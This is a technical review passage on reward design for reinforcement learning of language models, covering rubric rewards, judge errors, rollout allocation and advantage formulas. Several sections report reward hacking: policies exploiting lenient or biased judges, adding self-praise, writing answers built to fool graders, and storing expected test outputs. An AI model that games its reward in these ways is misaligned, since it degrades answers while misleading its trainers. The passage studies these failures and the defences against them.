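Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the two causes separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using about 12,500 medical prompts in some runs and about 19,800 science prompts in others. The reward was a weighted sum of a judge model's yes-or-no verdicts on the rubric criteria. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At each checkpoint, three larger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers to produce a reference score. A criterion counted towards this score only if all three agreed that the answer met it.

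With the weak judge, the training score rose steeply while the reference score rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two scores rose together. The team also examined criteria on which the policy had gained credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The table shows how much of this new credit, by weight, all three reference models rejected.

| Subject | Weak judge, start to end of training | Strong judge, range during training |
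|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

The share of new credits granted wrongly could have risen under the weak judge even if the policy got no better at fooling it. Suppose the judge wrongly grants 40 new credits between any two checkpoints. If the policy also earns 60 genuine credits early in training but only 20 later, the wrong share rises from 40% to 67% even though the number of errors stays the same.

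HealthBench provides better evidence, because GPT-4.1 graded it and took no part in training. When the medical policy was trained with the weak judge, its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say the policy lost 25% of its gain, but their figures give 19%. When it was trained with the strong judge, the score peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Each configuration had only one run.

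Before training, the team measured how often candidate judges disagreed with the majority of the reference models. Wrong passes made up 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. These are shares of all verdicts, including those on criteria the answers met. If about 70% of the science criteria were unmet, as the untrained model's reference score of 0.30 suggests, GPT-4o-mini passed roughly 28% of the unmet ones.

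A language model sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited cases from all four runs into three types. In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, although the judge was instructed to require every part. In 34.6%, the judge inferred something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

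In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) showed that a biased judge can make a policy worse. They deliberately biased the reward for Qwen3-4B by adding a bonus of 0.5 to its ordinary rubric score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, which was either certain words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, a policy trained without a bonus scored 47.4, and one trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1.

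Features spread sooner if they were already more common in good answers. On an instruction-following dataset, exploitation began at step 116 for the favoured words and step 478 for self-praise. Early in training, successful answers were slightly more likely to contain the favoured words and less likely to contain self-praise. A bonus of 0.5 is probably larger than most accidental biases, so the damage may be smaller in ordinary training.

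### When the rubric leaves something out

A strong judge did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had their three reference models compare the untrained model's answers with those of the medical policy trained under the strong judge. The reference models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. In the comparison without the rubric, they also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

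| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same models judged the answers with and without the rubric, so a weak judge cannot explain the reversal. But even without the rubric, the judges were instructed to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41, while the score under the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.21 to 0.31. Whether training made the policy worse therefore depends partly on who sets the standard.

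To look for a cause, the team had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for avoiding something, such as factual errors, carried 8.6%. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

During training, the share of criteria for what to include that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for what to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the rise added about 13.4 points of reward and the fall removed about 0.2, so neglecting what to avoid barely lowered the reward. The drop came from explicit prohibitions, such as not inventing eligibility rules, where satisfaction fell from 59.4% to 53.0%. The policy satisfied slightly more of the criteria that required the judge to verify facts.

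Answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more factual claims (r = 0.44) and more incorrect ones (r = 0.20), but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed (r = −0.01). Longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues do not claim that these correlations establish the cause.

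### When easy criteria make up for important ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem mainly to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. The study uses two measures from HealthBench. "Coverage" is the score on the criteria written for each particular conversation. "Appropriateness" is the score on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which practising physicians wrote. These criteria check, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or leaves it hard to find in the text. Both scores are the points an answer earns as a percentage of the positive points available, averaged over conversations.

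The team trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts for 300 steps, with ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the judge. The consensus criteria were not used in training, and a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both coverage and appropriateness. With the weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case.

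An experiment on the reward helps explain the fall. The team edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and rescored them. Mentioning one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

#### Protocol-level rubrics

The proposed remedy sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for a prompt into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. If $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$ and $\tilde w_k$ is their total weight, the reward is

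$$r_i=\frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k\prod_{j\in I_k}c_{ij}}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

A response earns all or none of the credit for each group of criteria, but it can earn partial credit overall by passing only some groups. A language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph, and the judge gives one verdict per paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which states a condition that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

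Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria in four groups of five, and the policy meets a particular criterion half the time. Under the weighted sum, learning to meet it every time adds 0.025 to the expected reward. If each group instead earns its quarter of the reward only when all five criteria are met, the gain depends on the other four criteria in the group. Assuming the criteria are met independently, the gain is 0.008 if the policy meets each of the other four half the time, and 0.082 if it meets each 90% of the time. Grouping therefore favors completing one group over meeting some of the criteria in several.

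| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Original criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall grade from a judge with the rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum with an added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
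| Protocol-level rubric with the added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

The protocol-level rubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost and slightly improved coverage, but the policy still finished 17.3 points below the untrained model. A single grade from a judge given the whole rubric did just as well, and Gunjal and colleagues had also found that kind of reward better than a weighted sum. Halving the limit on answer length barely helped, and appropriateness was 27.1. On science questions, the rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points on a similar measure, while rewards that kept the original wording recovered at most 3.2.

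The added criterion in the table is that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it to the weighted sum recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as the 8.9 from grouping the original criteria. Omissions from the rubric therefore seem to matter about as much as the weighted sum, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation too. But the added criterion is close to what the consensus criteria measure, and it makes up between a sixth and a third of the total weight, so part of its effect may come from training on something very like the test.

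Judge error also contributed. The team compared verdicts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro with those from a judge in the same family as the training judge. For the untrained model, the related judge gave a pass where DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a fail on 27.5% of all consensus criteria checked. For the policies trained with the weighted sum, that share rose to about 45%.

#### The KL penalty and supervised fine-tuning

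The runs so far had no KL penalty. The next table shows appropriateness, then coverage, for several values of its coefficient $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Weighted sum | Protocol-level rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 / 32.1 | 36.8 / 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 / 28.8 | 36.9 / 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 / 27.7 | 48.0 / 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 / 28.4 | 53.6 / 28.4 |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that the penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping the model from learning. The weighted-sum results fit this conclusion, since a small penalty reduced coverage without restoring much appropriateness and a large one kept the policy close to the untrained model. But the protocol-level rubric with $\beta=0.01$ is a useful compromise. The model trained this way kept 3.9 of the 8.4 points of coverage gained without a penalty, and its appropriateness was only 6.1 points below the untrained model's.

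Supervised fine-tuning scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than training with any of these rewards. Its ordinary HealthBench score was about the same as the protocol-level rubric's, at 35.1 against 34.7. Each training answer had the highest rubric score of six candidates, so an answer can score high on the rubric and also be appropriate. The comparison is not controlled, because the fine-tuned model learned from about 26,000 example answers across medicine, science, writing and dialogue.

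Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 65.2% to 59.5%, while the protocol-level policy stayed at 65.1%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 12 points, while the protocol-level rubric raised it by about 7.

### Checks outside the training score

A developer can see this kind of decline only with a measure that the policy isn't trained on. In *Rubric Dropout*, GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward for Qwen3-8B. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, graded the policy's answers to separate benchmark prompts. On the hard subset of HealthBench, the policy's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini for the same answers rose to 72%. On ResearchQA, a set of questions about research topics, its score from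 Sonnet fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

The proposed defence leaves out a random share of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer in a group. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average ResearchQA score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, and the HealthBench score from 28.2% to 30.1%. The ordinary run's best checkpoint on ResearchQA was still ten points above the defended run's late average. Stopping the ordinary run at that checkpoint would therefore have helped more than the defence, although choosing the best checkpoint after the fact slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping in practice.

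Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to tell, without an outside judge, when to stop training. They put the rubric in the prompt, sample answers from the policy, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure closely tracked the reference score (r = 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of the reference score's peak. It can't detect what a rubric omits, because it compares the policy with answers written to satisfy that same rubric.

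Judges can also disagree. In blind comparisons on science questions, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the weighted-sum policy in 1.2% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave more credit for completeness. It scored 0.62 on HealthBench's test of agreement with physicians, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, so a good agreement score does not establish which judge to trust on a new kind of answer.

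Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, try to prevent wrong credit during judging. Their prompts are questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a number or a time, a language model extracts the value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two. For other criteria, a language model judges the answer against a written reference but doesn't see the image, so it can't solve the problem itself and credit the answer for its own solution. An answer that fails any essential criterion gets a reward of 0, even if it meets all the minor ones.

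The team tested the judging system on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately bad ones. The last three columns show how often it wrongly gave credit.

| Setup | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defences | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Judge sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Extractor sees the correct value | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
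| No comparison by program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The setup without the program was the most accurate on ordinary answers but gave more wrong credit than the full system. A developer who chose a judge by that accuracy alone would therefore have picked one that is easier to exploit. The test used constructed answers, so it doesn't show how much each defence would change a trained policy. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes a complementary approach, repairing defects in the rubric before reinforcement learning begins.

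### Pass/fail rewards can be exploited too

A pass/fail reward is only as reliable as its test. A program can pass a fixed set of unit tests by storing the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. A lenient yes-or-no judge can make the same mistakes on a single question as on a list of criteria. *AdvancedIF* recommends an all-or-nothing reward, and Mahmoud and colleagues note that its team saw models add artifacts and wordy self-evaluations to fool the judge.

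Checking an answer by program doesn't remove the risk if a language model first has to find the answer in the response. In the test by Yu and colleagues, responses wrongly earned credit on program-checked criteria 10.5% of the time when they had no final answer and 21.4% of the time when they were written to fool the judge. For the latter, the rate was lower, at 13.7%, on criteria left to the judge's opinion.

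False passes are especially harmful on hard prompts. Suppose a test accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If the policy answers correctly 10% of the time, about 8% of the passing answers are wrong. If it answers correctly 0.1% of the time, about 91% of the passing answers are wrong, and GRPO reinforces them as strongly as correct answers.

As with a rubric, random errors do less harm than consistent ones. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$ and the test accepts the same fraction $f$ of every kind of wrong answer, the expected reward is $p+(1-p)f$. Its gradient is $(1-f)\nabla p$, which is smaller than $\nabla p$ but points the same way. The gradient's direction changes when some kinds of wrong answer pass more often than others. For example, if honest attempts pass 10% of the time and a trick passes 18% of the time, a policy that maximizes the reward will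 learn the trick.

When a rubric has several criteria, a judge's mistaken passes help poor answers more under partial credit and nearly complete answers more under all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a judge passes 28% of unmet criteria, independently, and a rubric has seven criteria of equal weight. An answer that meets none of them earns an average of 0.28 with partial credit, but has only about a 1 in 7,400 chance of passing under all-or-nothing scoring. If an answer meets six, a mistaken pass on the seventh raises its reward from 0.86 to 1 with partial credit and from 0 to 1 under all-or-nothing scoring. A passage that fools the judge on every criterion would earn full reward under either method.

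Two experiments suggest different answers about which reward is easier to game. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a version of the protocol-level rubric that merged all the criteria into a single description, so the judge gave each answer one pass or fail. The policy trained with this version scored 36.9 on appropriateness and 33.5 on coverage, both higher than the policy trained with the weighted sum. But the merged version also rewrote the criteria and added a failure clause, so the gain can't be attributed to pass/fail scoring alone. In about two-thirds of groups, every answer received the same reward, so the policy learned from fewer groups, which may have limited how far it drifted. Its appropriateness score still ended 17.2 points below the untrained model's.

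Yu and colleagues found the opposite for questions about images. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets, using either their rubric reward or a pass/fail check of the final answer. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, the rubric policies scored 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, and the pass/fail policies scored 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. The untrained model scored 73.5. With longer training, the pass/fail policies more often levelled off or declined, which could reflect overfitting to the training questions as well as gaming. This rubric also had two protections that the medical weighted sum lacked. A program checked many of the criteria, and an answer that failed an essential one received no reward.

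## How should a training run be set up when most prompts show no contrast?

A developer can estimate before training how many prompts will teach the policy anything. The test samples as many answers per prompt from the base policy as the run will use and scores those same answers with every reward under consideration. For each reward $R$, the figure to compare is the contrast rate over prompts $q$, which Liu and colleagues write in *SCOPE-RL* as

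$$\eta_R=\mathbb{P}_q\big[\mathrm{Var}(R(q,y_1),\dots,R(q,y_G))>0\big]$$

Since every reward scores the same answers, any difference between two contrast rates comes from the rewards.

The test should use the prompt template, sampling temperature and length limit of the planned run, because all three can change the result. Nie and colleagues report that untrained Qwen3.5-9B solved 25.5% of the GSM8K test questions when it always chose the most probable next token. It solved 81.4% on a subset of 200 questions with random sampling and up to 512 tokens per answer.

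### An invented test on 100 prompts

Suppose a developer plans a run with groups of six answers and a rubric of 25 criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all 25. The developer first samples six answers to each of 100 prompts. The table sorts the prompts by how many of their answers pass and shows how many prompts have contrast under each reward. The reward in the last column gives 0 to every failed answer and grades the passing ones on extra qualities, such as clarity.

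| Six answers to the prompt | Prompts | Contrast with pass/fail | Contrast with partial credit | Contrast with extra credit after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fail | 62 | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| Mixed | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All pass | 18 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 67 | 34 |

Partial credit raises the share of prompts that show contrast from 20% to 67%, entirely by separating answers to all-fail prompts. It can't separate answers to all-pass prompts, because an answer that meets all 25 criteria scores 1 under both partial credit and pass/fail. Extra credit after a pass helps only with all-pass prompts.

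The developer could not choose a reward based on the contrast rate alone. If every response passed on 62 of 100 prompts and every response failed on 18, the contrast rate would still be 20%, but partial credit could help with at most 18 prompts. Harder prompts or stricter criteria would make more sense in that case.

A test on 100 prompts is precise enough for this purpose. The standard error of a 20% share is four percentage points, so the test can distinguish 20% from 67% but not from 25%.

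Six failures are weak evidence that a policy can't solve a prompt, however. A policy that solves a prompt on 10% of attempts will fail six times in a row 53% of the time. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) found that for more than 28% of the MATH training questions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, needed at least eight attempts to get its first correct answer. A developer should therefore sample perhaps 64 more answers to each all-fail prompt. If some pass, more rollouts may be enough. If none do, the policy probably needs easier prompts, hints, a warm start or partial credit.

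The developer should also read some of the failed answers. If many are right but in the wrong format, the developer should fix the instructions or the checking script before changing anything else.

### How large a group would have to be

The simplest way to keep a binary reward is to sample more answers per prompt. If each answer passes with probability $p$, the number needed for a chance $c$ of at least one pass is

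$$G\ge\frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

| Success probability $p$ | Answers for an even chance of a pass | Answers for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.0035 | 198 | 855 |

The last row uses the share of answers that would have passed all-or-nothing scoring in the heart-medicine study by Ahmadi and colleagues, which used groups of six answers. Larger groups are practical at $p=0.1$, but at $p=0.0035$ a group of 198 would still have no passing answers half the time. Larger groups also help little on a prompt that the policy nearly always passes, because the developer would have to generate many answers to get one failure.

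### Discarding groups without contrast

Dynamic sampling keeps the group size fixed and replaces the groups that have no contrast. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, generates 16 responses per prompt, discards groups in which all the responses pass or all fail, and continues until the batch is full. When the team added this step to a run that already had several other improvements, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 42% to 50%, a gain of two to three of the 30 problems, averaged over 32 attempts at each.

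Dynamic sampling makes each update more useful because every group in the batch contributes, but the policy learns nothing from the discarded prompts. If 20% of prompts show contrast, the policy answers five prompts on average for each one that enters the batch. The selection also favours moderately difficult prompts. With groups of 16 answers, a prompt that the policy solves half the time almost always enters the batch, while one that it solves 1% of the time enters about 15% of the times it is sampled.

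How much time the extra answers add depends on the system. *DAPO* reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling, and argues that the added time can be small because a few very long answers usually determine how long generation takes. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, report that dynamic sampling made their training significantly slower. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *COPO*, report that small models waste the most, because most of their discarded groups are all-fail.

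A developer can avoid generating answers for all-pass prompts. Liu, Qian and colleagues trained models to call software tools and found that only about 20% of prompts gave a useful signal. Many of the others were all-pass. A prompt that was all-pass in one epoch was all-pass again in the next more than 80% of the time on single-turn tasks and more than 90% of the time on multi-turn tasks. The team therefore skipped prompts that the policy had recently solved every time. They also updated the policy on only a subset of the generated answers, chosen so that the rewards varied as much as possible. Together, the two changes let training reach comparable accuracy 1.7 times as fast on single-turn tasks and 2.6 times as fast on multi-turn tasks.

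Their data also show that one test before training is not enough. They had already removed prompts that were too easy or too hard for the policy, and most of the remaining prompts still gave no signal. A prompt can also change category as the policy improves or forgets, so skipped prompts should return now and then. Liu, Qian and colleagues describe the skipping as temporary, but in their formula a removed prompt never comes back.

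### Moving rollouts between prompts

Adaptive allocation gives some prompts more rollouts than others while keeping the total fixed. It should assign them one at a time. To see why, suppose a developer has 16 rollouts to split between two prompts, one that the policy solves 50% of the time and one that it solves 5% of the time.

| Allocation | Chance of contrast, easier prompt | Chance of contrast, harder prompt |
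|---|---|---|
| Eight each | 99% | 34% |
| Four and twelve, fixed in advance | 88% | 46% |
| Easier prompt until it has a pass and a fail, then the harder one | Nearly 100% | 49% |

The fixed split gains about as much on one prompt as it loses on the other. The sequential rule gains on both, because the easier prompt needs only three answers on average. But a group of two or three answers gives a noisier update than a group of eight.

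Moradi Kalarde and colleagues build a method called AdaRoll-GRPO on this idea. It keeps a running estimate of each prompt's success probability and uses it to choose which prompt gets the next rollout. They calculate the selection rule before training, so it adds no optimization work during the run. They report consistent improvements over GRPO with the same number of rollouts.

The result of a rule for allocating rollouts across prompts depends on what the rule maximizes. One option is the smallest reward variance of any prompt in the batch. If the policy can't solve one prompt at all, that minimum is zero for every allocation, so it can't guide the choice. Another option is the number of prompts with at least one pass, where one unsolvable prompt doesn't affect the count for the others.

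*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead predicts each prompt's success probability and allocates rollouts to reduce noise in the whole batch's gradient. This goal differs from finding rare passes, and it can favour prompts that already have contrast because a binary reward varies most when the policy passes half the time. *XRPO* (2025) gives priority to prompts where another rollout would most reduce uncertainty about the reward, but treats hard and rarely sampled prompts separately so that they aren't neglected.

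When the first eight answers to a prompt all fail, AERO, the method in *Train Less, Learn More*, samples extra answers two at a time. Once one passes, AERO trains on that pass and one failure, with advantages of +1 and −1. If the model were trained on all the answers instead, a single pass among ten would have an advantage of +3. AERO saves computation partly by giving up the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes.

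### Easier prompts and hints

Changing the prompts can help when the policy never succeeds and more rollouts would all fail too. In the star-graph experiment, mixing in suitable easier puzzles made the hard ones learnable with the same binary reward. A developer who lacks easier prompts can make a hard one easier by adding a hint. If a hint raises the success probability from 0.001 to 0.2, the chance of contrast in a group of eight rollouts rises from 0.8% to 83%.

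When a prompt has no successful rollouts, *XRPO* adds verified solutions to similar tasks before the prompt and samples again. It uses ordinary rollouts for prompts with at least one success.

*SCOPE-RL* uses sub-questions. Before training, a stronger model breaks each problem into a chain of smaller questions with answers that a program can check. The policy sees the sub-questions but not their answers. During training it first tries the original problem eight times. If fewer than half of the attempts succeed, it tries again with the sub-questions, and the reward becomes

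$$R=\frac12\cdot\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i+\frac12\,u_m\,c$$

Here $m$ is the number of sub-questions, $u_i$ is 1 if sub-answer $i$ and all the earlier ones are correct, and $c$ is 1 if the final answer is correct. With four sub-questions, an attempt that gets the first two right and the third wrong earns 0.25. An attempt that gets all four right but the final answer wrong earns 0.5. The rule stops the policy from earning credit for guessing a late sub-answer, but it also gives 0 to an attempt that gets the first sub-question wrong but the final answer right.

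Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,400 mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics and science benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO reached 55.8% and the sub-question method 65.9%. Using sub-questions for every problem gave 58.5%, and using fixed difficulty labels to decide which problems got them gave 58.9%. The method did better because it used sub-questions only where the current policy needed them.

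The ten-point gain may not be due to partial credit, because the sub-questions also act as hints. The comparison also matched the number of optimization steps but not the number of answers generated, and each problem that switched to sub-questions needed a second group of rollouts.

A policy trained with hints may come to depend on them, so the run has to remove them at some point. *SCOPE-RL* removes them in a second stage that uses only the original problems. EvoCoT, another method it cites, starts the policy partway through a verified solution and gradually shortens the part it provides.

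### Supervised warm starts

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions can also raise the success probability before reinforcement learning begins. The comparison in *BV-Blend*, by Chang and colleagues, suggests that this can greatly reduce performance outside the training subject. All the models in the table started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The LUFFY method adds solutions from another model during reinforcement learning instead of before it.

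| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

The warm start added 2.7 points in mathematics but lost 12.5 points on the other benchmarks. LUFFY scored higher in mathematics without that loss, so the timing or amount of imitation may matter more than the solutions themselves. In Aphale and Liu's programming runs, the versions with the most fine-tuning declined furthest during GRPO. A short warm start, stopped once groups begin to show contrast, is therefore safer than fine-tuning until the success rate stops rising.

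A warm start can also use reinforcement learning with a graded reward. In the DELTA experiment, a partial-credit stage first produced the few passes that the pass/fail stage needed.

### The Sign advantage

All the remedies so far try to produce contrast. Nie and colleagues instead change the advantage so that groups without contrast still produce an update:

$$A=2r-1$$

The Sign advantage gives every pass +1 and every fail −1, regardless of how the other answers in the group scored. Training therefore makes every answer in an all-fail group less probable and every answer in an all-pass group more probable.

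They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps and tested it on 1,319 questions. The untrained model scored 25.5%.

| Advantage | Groups of four | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.4% | 81.7% |
| Sign | 73.8% | 85.8% |

Nie and colleagues label the comparison runs DrGRPO, but these runs divide by the standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does. The seven runs averaged 2.9 points above their starting model, and even the worst, at 26.5%, was slightly above it. Sign's improvement therefore accounts for almost all of the 45-point gap. The gap is too large to be luck, since Sign's worst run with groups of four scored 64.6% and GRPO's best scored 30.6%.

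#### Where the gain did not come from

The average update can't explain a gap of that size. As with any fixed reference, Sign's average update is proportional to $\nabla p$, and here it is $2\nabla p$. Nie and colleagues calculate that GRPO with groups of four has an average update of $1.425\,\nabla p$ when $p=0.25$. Extending their sum to any success probability gives

$$\big(1.5-0.40\,p(1-p)\big)\nabla p$$

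The factor lies between 1.4 and 1.5 for every prompt, easy or hard. Sign's average update therefore points in the same direction as GRPO's and is at most 43% larger. The optimizer cancels much of that difference because it rescales gradients. Another method in the study, with a factor of 1.016 at $p=0.25$, had a smaller average update than GRPO there and still reached 45.9%.

Nie and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy to whether a method uses the groups without contrast. That is possible, but they don't test it directly with any of the six methods they compare. A direct test would use the Sign advantage only in mixed groups and set it to zero elsewhere. By their formulas, this would keep at least half of Sign's average update. If accuracy then fell to GRPO's level, the groups without contrast would be the likely cause of Sign's higher accuracy.

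Groups in which every answer fails may help by keeping the policy exploring a variety of answers. If a policy can't solve a prompt at all, the updates that lower the probability of its failed answers cancel out on average, but each one still moves probability away from the answers just sampled and towards others. This could also make training less stable. With groups of four, Sign's results varied by 25 points between runs, compared with four points for GRPO.

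#### Format, group size and other tasks

Much of the gain may also come from something other than better arithmetic. On the 200 questions with random sampling and the 512-token limit, the untrained model scored 81.4%, the GRPO model 85.3% and the Sign model 93.2%, so Sign's lead over GRPO shrinks from 45 points to eight. The untrained model could evidently solve most of the problems already. Training allowed only 256 tokens per answer, so the Sign runs probably learned to finish in time or to write the answer where the checking script looked for it, which would have raised their scores on the main test.

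Group size had an even larger effect than the choice of advantage. GRPO with groups of eight beat Sign with groups of four. For a given policy, doubling the group size can at most double the share of groups with contrast, but GRPO's gain over the untrained model grew from 2.9 points with groups of four to 56.2 with groups of eight. The policy may have found a skill, such as using the right answer format, and then quickly begun using it more often. Group size was not the only difference, because the runs with groups of eight also accumulated gradients over twice as many batches and had a limit of 192 tokens.

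The results on other tasks and models are weaker. With groups of eight, Sign averaged 29.3% over three runs on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 32.3% for GRPO. Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller model, scored 17.4% on GSM8K both before and after training with Sign. Nie and colleagues did not compare Sign with dynamic sampling. A developer limited to very small groups could reasonably try Sign in a short run, but larger groups are the better first choice where memory allows.

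#### Baselines from other prompts

*BV-Blend* takes a less drastic approach. It sorts prompts into clusters by meaning and tracks the average and variance of past rewards in each cluster. It blends these with the current group's average and variance, giving the history more weight when it is less uncertain. Suppose 20% of past answers in a cluster passed and the history has a weight of 0.8. In an all-fail group, the baseline is 0.16, the blended standard deviation is 0.36, and every answer has an advantage of −0.45.

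In the comparison that included the warm starts, *BV-Blend* scored 51.7 in mathematics and 64.1 on the other benchmarks, ahead of GRPO on both. Han and colleagues' *COPO* makes a similar change by comparing a group's average reward with the averages of the other prompts in the batch. When every answer in a group fails, both methods provide a signal that the policy did worse than expected, but neither can rank the answers by how close they came to passing.

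### Changing the reward

Ranking the failures requires a reward that scores them differently. A developer who has a reliable test of the final answer can keep it and combine it with a rubric in several ways.

One option is the blended reward in *V-Rubrics* by Tian and colleagues, which gives weight $\alpha$ to the final answer and $1-\alpha$ to the rubric. A correct answer that meets no criteria scores $\alpha$, and a wrong answer that meets all of them scores $1-\alpha$, so every correct answer outranks every wrong one only if $\alpha$ is above 0.5. In a group where every answer is wrong, GRPO's normalization cancels the weight, as long as $\alpha$ is below 1.

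A program can also check part of the rubric, as in Yu and colleagues' method for image questions. There, the language model that writes the criteria can choose only from checking functions that suit the task, such as a text comparison for reading a sign or a position check for locating an object.

A stricter combination gives rubric credit only after a pass. The second stage of *SCOPE-RL* gives every wrong answer 0. For a correct answer, a judge labels each reasoning step, and the reward rises with the share of useful steps and falls with redundant or mistaken steps and with length. This stage barely changed average accuracy, from 65.9% to 66.4%, but it cut the average response from 6,948 tokens to 5,815. A developer whose groups are mostly all-pass may want this approach because it improves answers that already succeed, but it does not help with all-fail groups.

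Training can also start with the graded reward and then switch to the binary one, an order supported by both DELTA and *SCOPE-RL*. In *SCOPE-RL*, average accuracy was 66.4% when the sub-question reward came first and 61.0% when the rewards of the two stages were mixed from the start. Liu and colleagues expected this because a reward that applies only to correct answers provides little signal until the policy produces enough of them.

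| Main problem | Remedies to try first | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| All-fail, with an occasional pass | Larger groups, adaptive rollouts | More generation |
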